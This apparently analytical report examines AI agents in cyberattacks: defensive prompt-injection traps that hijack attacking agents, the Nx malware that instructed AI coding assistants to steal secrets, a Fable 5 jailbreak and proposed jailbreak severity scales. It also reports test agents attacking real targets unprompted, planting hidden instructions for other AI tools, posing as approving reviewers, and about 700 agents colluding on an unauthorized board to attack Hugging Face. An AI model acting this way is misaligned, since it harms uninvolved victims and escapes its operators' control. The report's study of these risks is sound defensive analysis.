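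## Agents that can be hijacked or that exceed their instructions

GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's work because the model made mistakes, and the organisations they attacked could have deliberately caused more. An agent that breaks into a network decides what to do next by reading file names, error messages and documents. The network's owner controls that text and can use it to mislead the agent, exploiting the same weakness that lets a job applicant mislead a recruiter's model.

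### Traps for an attacker's agent

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, were among the first to turn this weakness into a defence. Their system, Mantis, runs decoys alongside a computer's real services. The decoys look easy to break into, but honest users have no reason to try. When an agent breaks into one, Mantis adds instructions for the agent to the decoy's reply, formatted so that a person wouldn't see them.

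The defender can use the instructions to send the agent through an endless tree of fake folders, with names that suggest valuable secrets, while the agent's operator pays for every step. More aggressively, the defender can use them to make the agent hand over control of the computer it runs on.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three practice machines with real weaknesses that Mantis had no information about. The three attacking agents ran on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without Mantis, the best agent broke into the machines about 95% of the time. With Mantis running, the attackers succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and the defence achieved its purpose in about 95%. Agents in the fake folders generally kept exploring, even when Mantis showed them thousands of folders at a time, which would have made a human suspicious. The defence failed mostly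 when an agent bungled its attack on the decoy and turned to the real weakness.

Pasquini and colleagues chose machines that were very easy to break into, because a decoy has little time to distract an agent from a weakness it can find at once. But the models are two years old, and the defence depends on the models following instructions they come across while working.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes a set of 15 defenses that depends less on agents' obedience. Most of them involve no planted instructions and instead exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as biases and limited memory, to hide valuable files, lure agents to bait that reveals their presence, or keep them stuck in loops. In tests, the techniques protected all 11 practice machines. Even an agent trained to ignore every instruction it finds in a file still has to rely on some of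 the file's contents to learn about the network.

### Tests on 2026 models

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys to security teams, tested newer models in *Context Bombs* (2026). Its researchers hid short texts in decoy passwords to trigger the attacking model's safeguards. They used five models to run 152 attacks on a simulated corporate cloud account. The agents gained full control of the account in 57% of runs without the texts and in 5% with them. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 93% to zero.

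Texts about dangerous biology stopped the Western models, while the Chinese models were often stopped by texts about politically sensitive subjects, at least when Chinese companies hosted the models. Refusals that Chinese developers train for censorship can therefore also protect a foreign company's passwords.

In *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), Schneier objects that this defense works only against agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own machines. Tracebit hadn't tested such models. Switching to one might still make an attacker somewhat less capable, since open-weight models are worse at hacking than the best hosted ones.

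Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) partly answers the objection. It covers nine techniques that work mainly by giving the agent false leads, and it excludes runs that ended in a refusal. Seven models attacked a deliberately vulnerable cloud account in 773 runs of up to two hours each. The table shows how many runs achieved at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

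| Attacking model | Ordinary decoys only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | All | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | All | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The most striking technique was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. By itself, it cut the four weakest performers' successful runs from 39 to 2 out of 40. Some agents treated the report as accurate and stopped early, although the real weaknesses were still open.

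Astra did much better, but the techniques still cut its average from 2.4 objectives per run to 1.1 and raised the cost of a run from $5.55 to $21.77. That is about $20 per objective, which is little for a gang that can demand a large ransom for what it steals. The delay probably matters more. Five minutes into the attack, agents had reached an objective in 41 of 71 runs with ordinary decoys and in none of the 70 runs with all nine techniques. Since decoys raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, defenders would have had that time to respond. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes an earlier Tracebit test in which the strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave defenders a head start of only about eight minutes.

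Tracebit stands to benefit from these results, and it ran only about ten attacks per model in each set-up. Even if none of 40 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a system that uses deception with an equally well-secured one that doesn't. This matters because defenders would fix any weakness they knew about, so traps are most useful against attacks on weaknesses they have missed.

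### Whether the advantage will last

Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive, and expects its research to end up in the training data for new ones. Attackers can also add defences to existing models. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested 14 variants of an attack on AI security agents. Every variant hijacked the agents until the researchers added four layers of filtering, which stopped them all. Criminals could add similar filters to their own agents.

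An attacker could also warn his agent about decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), the attacking agent from *Rouxii* (2026) correctly identified publicly available decoys 97% of the time when its instructions listed telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't. A defender who writes his own decoys can avoid the known signs, at least for a while.

But a more suspicious agent isn't necessarily a better attacker. Cox reports that warning agents about possible deception made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. An agent that expects decoys everywhere will leave some real targets alone, and the fake security report exploited this caution. An attacker therefore needs an agent that can tell deception from the real thing, which is harder to achieve than making it more suspicious.

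Developers of hosted models have strong commercial reasons to make their agents hard to hijack, because honest customers don't want strangers controlling their assistants. That resistance also protects people who misuse the models. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model to avoid refusals and bans has agents that are more exposed to hijacking. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash resist hijacking remarkably poorly given how well they do on ordinary benchmarks.

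The same experiments showed that every model's resistance fell significantly when a more capable AI system wrote the planted text. A defender who plants text as a trap can openly buy access to the best hosted models to write it. The defender's advantage may therefore last longest against attackers who run their own models, whom safeguards on hosted models can't reach. This depends on open-weight developers continuing to neglect resistance to planted text, but their honest customers give them a reason to improve it.

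Traps can also force an attacker to have people supervise the agents again. Pasquini and colleagues predicted this in 2024 and argued that it would make attacks more expensive and harder to automate. GTG-1002's operators already spent a few minutes reviewing the model's findings at important moments. An attacker who runs hundreds of agents at once can't review the findings of all of them this way.

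*Say Shibboleth* also describes decoys that can reveal which model is attacking without hijacking it. To reach the bait, the agent has to write something, such as a record of the change it wants to make, and models differ in wording and in the details they include. With 15 candidate models, the method identified the right one at least 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for a random guess. Agents told to give a false name still left useful traces in their writing. If the model is hosted, the victim could alert its developer, who might find the attacker's account in its logs, but with an open-weight model there is no account to find.

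Better technique can't solve one problem with the aggressive version of Mantis, in which the defender takes over the computer running the attacking agent. That computer may belong to another victim, in which case the defender would be breaking into an innocent person's machine.

### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, an attacker used AI tools on other people's computers in this way. Nx is a free tool for building software, with about 4.6 million downloads a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). The attacker stole a key for publishing new versions of Nx and released several that contained malicious code. The malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025, *s1ngularity*).

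On each programmer's computer, the code collected access keys and other secrets and posted them publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It also checked for AI coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and told any it found to look for more files worth stealing. The assistants already had their owners' accounts and permissions.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an investigation by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that over 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The attacker then used the stolen keys to make public more than 6,700 private code collections from at least 480 accounts. Two-thirds of those accounts belonged to organisations.

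The AI assistants contributed little to this. About half of the victims had one installed, and some of those assistants weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the malicious requests. Amazon's assistant, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, while Google's Gemini refused less often. The attacker reworded the request during the campaign, and one new version was refused more often. When assistants complied, they often searched only the folder that contained Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

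The AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that step produced, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the whole attack. Ordinary code that copied keys from known places did nearly all the damage. Slow clean-up probably added more to the damage than the AI assistants did, because almost 90% of the leaked GitHub keys still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the pages that displayed them.

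Almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini failed because, by default, the assistant could read files only in the folder where it was working. Claude's refusals stopped roughly the same share of the requests to Claude. Unlike a refusal, the folder limit doesn't require judging anyone's intentions, which is an advantage when the request is for a list of files that an honest programmer might also want.

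Wiz explains the attacker's choice as a trade-off, in which an AI assistant makes malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect but adds many ways for it to fail. Assistants have become much better at long tasks since August 2025, so a similar attack might now find more. As with stolen keys, monitoring accounts would help little, and banning the account would punish the victim.

AI Now, a policy research institute, has shown that attackers can hijack agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI when people use them to check whether outside software is safe. Instructions hidden in the software can lead the agent to run the malicious code it was supposed to find, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need malicious code already running on the victim's computer. Installing an agent as a precaution may therefore give an attacker a new way into the computer.

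### Attacks that nobody requested

An agent in one of AISI's tests tried a similar trick without being asked. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, it submitted a contribution to a software project that contained hidden instructions for other AI tools. A second agent then posed as a reviewer who had approved the code.

This was one of 19 "unsanctioned" actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI identified. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the actions targeted real people and organisations, though AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so Willison is not surprised that they attacked real targets.

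IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective. If that is right, the agent had no separate aims that conflicted with its operator's, but it pursued its task too single-mindedly. This is a different failure from Claude inventing passwords for GTG-1002, and it would concern a different kind of criminal.

In September 2026, AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra before its release, having tested it again with the cyber classifiers off but this time entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, as the Nx attacker did, so a successful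 one can harm thousands of strangers.

Those rates count completed attacks, so they combine an agent's tendency to overreach with its skill at hacking. Sol may have tried as often and failed more. A separate simulation suggests that Astra isn't more prone to misbehaviour than Sol in general. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, across 54,218 tasks each, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The flagged cases, such as an agent reading Slack messages with a credential it had found, suggest that these tasks resembled everyday office work, whereas a criminal's tasks would be closer to AISI's.

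The most serious known case of overreach happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR investigated independently and found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought their main purpose was more likely to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked than to steal the answers.

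The attack wasn't misuse, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. But it shows that even if misuse requires control, poor control isn't reassuring. A company with no connection to the test became a victim because the agents were poorly controlled.

### What overreach would cost a criminal

Suppose a spy has ten networks to search, and any attack outside them would expose him. If his agent overreached as often as Astra did in AISI's simulation, and each run were independent, he would have a 3% chance of finishing all ten undetected (0.708¹⁰). At Sol's rate, it would be 52%. If only one in three unrequested attacks exposed him, these figures would rise to 36% and 81%. AISI presumably designed its simulation to give agents an opportunity to overreach, so they might do so less often in a typical intrusion. But Astra, the more capable model, could well be the worse choice for him, even though it is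 better at breaking in.

A spy may also find out too late what his agents have done. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, although it had good reason to investigate and full access to its own records. A criminal with a few rented servers might learn what his agents had done only when it was in the news and the victims were already investigating.

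An agent that exceeds its instructions can also spoil a plan without exposing anyone. A group that wants to disable one company's factory on a particular day loses the element of surprise if an agent attacks a supplier a week earlier. In the Hugging Face case, about 500 of the agents didn't join in, so a criminal who ran many copies of a model couldn't assume they would all make the same mistake or all follow the same plan.

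None of this matters much to an attacker who doesn't care whom he harms. An extortion gang may profit from an unplanned victim. A saboteur who wants as much disruption as possible benefits if an agent compromises widely used software without being told to. Such attackers also have less to lose from exposure if they are beyond the reach of the victims' police or expect to be caught anyway. The risk of overreach therefore restrains attackers who need secrecy and precision more than it restrains indiscriminate ones.

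Careful attackers can reduce the problem. IT Brief UK reports advice that companies block their agents' open internet access by default and monitor the agents in real time. Both measures would also work for a criminal. If he allows his agent to connect only to the target's network, it can't easily attack a supplier elsewhere. But he would then lose some of the unexpected routes that make a persistent agent effective, and monitoring the agent would take some of the labour he was using it to save.

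Developers are also trying to stop their agents from exceeding their instructions, because this harms honest customers too. If they succeed, the agents will become more useful to everyone, including spies. AISI's figures come from models without their cyber classifiers, which ordinary customers can't switch off. The people most likely to run an agent without them are its developer, official testers and anyone who has stolen the model's parameters. A state intelligence service might manage such a theft, and it usually has more reason than a gang of extortionists to worry that the agent will exceed its instructions.

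## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its strongest model in two forms to try to keep ordinary customers from running it without cyber safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, who were to use it to defend computer systems. Three days after the release, the US government restricted both because of a jailbreak of Fable 5.

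### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a detailed account of what happened, though only from one party's perspective. It reports that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to keep them from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

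On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, after 19 days, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in close contact with the government. The classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

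The 99% applies to one known method, and somebody who varied it might do better. Even with the original method, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says what does get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 blocked requests of the same kind should be easy to notice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which reported that Fable 5's safeguards held, came out four weeks after the model's return, so FAR.AI probably tested the model with the new classifier.

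According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the order also seemed to alarm OpenAI enough that it held back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and introduced them in stages.

### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Governments use export controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and officials apparently feared that hostile hackers could now use Mythos 5's abilities through Fable 5. The two are the same model underneath, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Anthropic had given officials some reason for this fear by describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Techzine also mentions a claim that the US National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems in hours rather than weeks.

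Anthropic replied that the jailbreak hadn't exposed any of this. In its tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

Fable 5 had refused such ordinary work because Anthropic gave its filters a much larger safety margin than those of any earlier Claude model. Anthropic therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get answers to requests within that margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It considers Amazon's discovery minor. If that is right, counting successful jailbreaks can be misleading, because a developer that blocks more harmless requests gives testers more of them to unlock.

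Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because its best public model was off the market. Anyone who has Amazon's report can easily repeat the comparison, though, by trying the same software on Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether the weaker models needed more attempts. Those models may also have had an easier task if the testers, who already knew about the flaws, showed them where to look.

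A bigger gap is that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report show only the minimum that the method could get out of Fable 5. To learn the maximum, someone would have to try the method on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, but it doesn't describe such a test.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic describes both as "extraordinarily strong" and says CAISI's researchers agree. That judgment concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could still have a serious weakness, so it doesn't confirm that the bypass was harmless. The lifting of the controls doesn't confirm it either, because by then the government had obtained a new classifier and Anthropic's promise of earlier access to future models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

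Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most and called the US response outsized, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. It was less sympathetic to what Anthropic did next, which it saw as an attempt to write rules for the whole industry.

The bypass probably gave attackers very little. They could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout the 19 days, and no export order could have taken it off their computers. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension mostly hurt honest customers, including the organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence. The order is easier to defend as a precaution. Officials had a report of a jailbreak in a three-day-old model and no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a disastrous one. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with them.

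### Anthropic's draft scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that get past cyber safeguards, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four things:

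- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores together determine a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

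The capability gain score depends partly on the quality of the answers. The score is lower if a jailbroken model mixes good and bad results that only an expert can tell apart, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement he wanted from the model. Novices in the biology trials had this difficulty. The score also depends on whether the results would help experts. This makes sense for the most advanced attacks but may undervalue a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners do something experts find easy.

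Amazon's discovery would apparently be CJS-0 on this scale, since Anthropic's tests suggest no capability gain. That rating is a little convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale just after losing its flagship product over the jailbreak. But the comparison with other tools predates the suspension. Goldstein and Sastry asked in 2024 whether a model improves on other methods, and researchers who run uplift trials measure the same thing.

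Anthropic also uses the comparison with other models to decide what Fable 5 may do. Its classifiers are supposed to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power stations. They also block "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits and breaking into systems to test them. Anthropic wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but allow searches for those they can, because defenders benefit from finding and fixing them. The searches Fable 5 may do therefore change when a competitor releases a better model.

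Outsiders had their own reasons to want a common scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August 2026 that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. With an agreed scale, a researcher could at least point to the score they think the company got wrong.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. Until then it advises against relying on the ratings. Ferreira finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though nobody has confirmed that Anthropic helped write it.

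The Forum scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components. It groups the components into severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easy it is to find and use), then combines the two into a final rating from low to critical. The table shows what the lowest and highest scores mean for each component, as Ferreira describes them.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
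| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | About as capable as the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the task runs automatically |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

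Capability gain has special weight because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating. Suppose a hosted model's filters wrongly stop it from saying whether a password is easy to guess, and somebody posts a prompt online that gets it to answer. Capability gain is 0 because free password checkers do this just as well, and scope is 0 because the prompt works only for this task. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery both score 3, since any beginner can find the prompt and use it at once. The capability gain of 0 rightly keeps the rating at the bottom, even though the total of 6 out of a possible 12 would otherwise suggest a moderately serious jailbreak.

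Simply adding the scores would be a mistake because the expected harm from a jailbreak is closer to a product than a sum. If a jailbreak gives nobody anything new, it doesn't matter how many people can use it. Adding scores can amount to multiplying if each point stands for a fixed multiple, as on a logarithmic scale, and Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit. But zero has no logarithm, so such a scale needs a separate rule for jailbreaks that add nothing. Without one, a jailbreak that scored 0, 3, 3 and 3 would total 9 and outrank one that scored 3, 3, 1 and 1, although only the second gives an attacker anything new.

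If the jailbroken model in the example could recognise weak passwords that every free checker misses, the capability gain would be above 0 and the other scores would start to count. A score of 3 would require the model to do about as well as it does without safeguards. Reaching that score therefore depends partly on the jailbreak tax, since a jailbreak that badly damages a model's abilities shouldn't get a 3.

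On the capability scale, a score of 0 compares the jailbroken model with everything else an attacker could use, while a score of 3 compares it with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak of a weak model could fit both descriptions if it restored all of the model's abilities but they did not exceed what free tools can do. Such a jailbreak should presumably score 0.

The difference also affects who can check a score. An outside researcher can often confirm a 0 by running an open-weight model on the same task, but confirming a 3 requires a version of the hosted model without its safeguards, which normally only the developer and official testers have.

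### A baseline that moves

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how the severity of a jailbreak depends on when it happens. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

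Log4Shell is a reassuring example because the world also became safer once people learned of the flaw and could install a fix. But the rating falls in the same way when attackers get better tools. As another invented example, suppose a jailbroken hosted model scores 74 points on a test of hacking skill, and freely available models improve while the hosted model stays the same.

| Time | Best freely available model | Jailbroken hosted model | Gain from the jailbreak | Best an attacker can do |
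|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 74 | 24 | 74 |
| After six months | 70 | 74 | 4 | 74 |
| After a year | 80 | 74 | 0 | 80 |

Once open-weight models can do the same hacking, jailbreaking a closed model gives attackers no added capability, even though they are then more dangerous than ever. This could happen quickly, since AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A jailbreak that deserved a high rating in June might deserve a zero by the following January.

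The rating can still serve its main purpose, which is to help developers decide what to fix first. Engineers waste their time if they spend a night fixing a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what Kimi K2.7 already offers. But governments can't infer from a fall in the ratings that AI-assisted hacking has become less of a threat. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with older ways of scoring ordinary software flaws, the best known of which is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The basic CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so it doesn't fall when attackers find another way into the same system.

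The rating can also be distorted by which alternatives a model is compared with. Suppose three companies have equally capable hosted models, the same jailbreak works on all three, and no free tool offers comparable help. Each company could rate the jailbreak of its own model zero, because an attacker could get the same help from the other two. Yet if all three fixed it, attackers could no longer get that help. This problem could arise in practice. According to Ferreira's explanation, the Forum's baseline includes other models with fewer safeguards, so one company's poor safeguards would lower the ratings of jailbreaks at other companies.

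A better baseline would include only alternatives that nobody can withdraw, such as published tools and open-weight models. Amazon's discovery would still be rated zero if Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7. This baseline also has a drawback, because a company could lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of its hosted model by releasing an equally capable open one. Its safeguards would have fewer serious failures on paper, but attackers could use the open model instead.

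Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) already called a "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from common practices. The Forum's members also set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a company adds safeguards when a model reaches such a threshold and could enable serious harm without them, though thresholds for advanced cyber risks are hard to set.

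A fixed threshold, like the "High" level that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, could capture the change that the jailbreak rating omits. The company would have to define it by what an attacker can do in total, such as breaking into a typical hospital's network without expert help. When free models catch up, it becomes more urgent for the hospital to strengthen its defences, even though a developer has less reason to rush a fix for a particular jailbreak.
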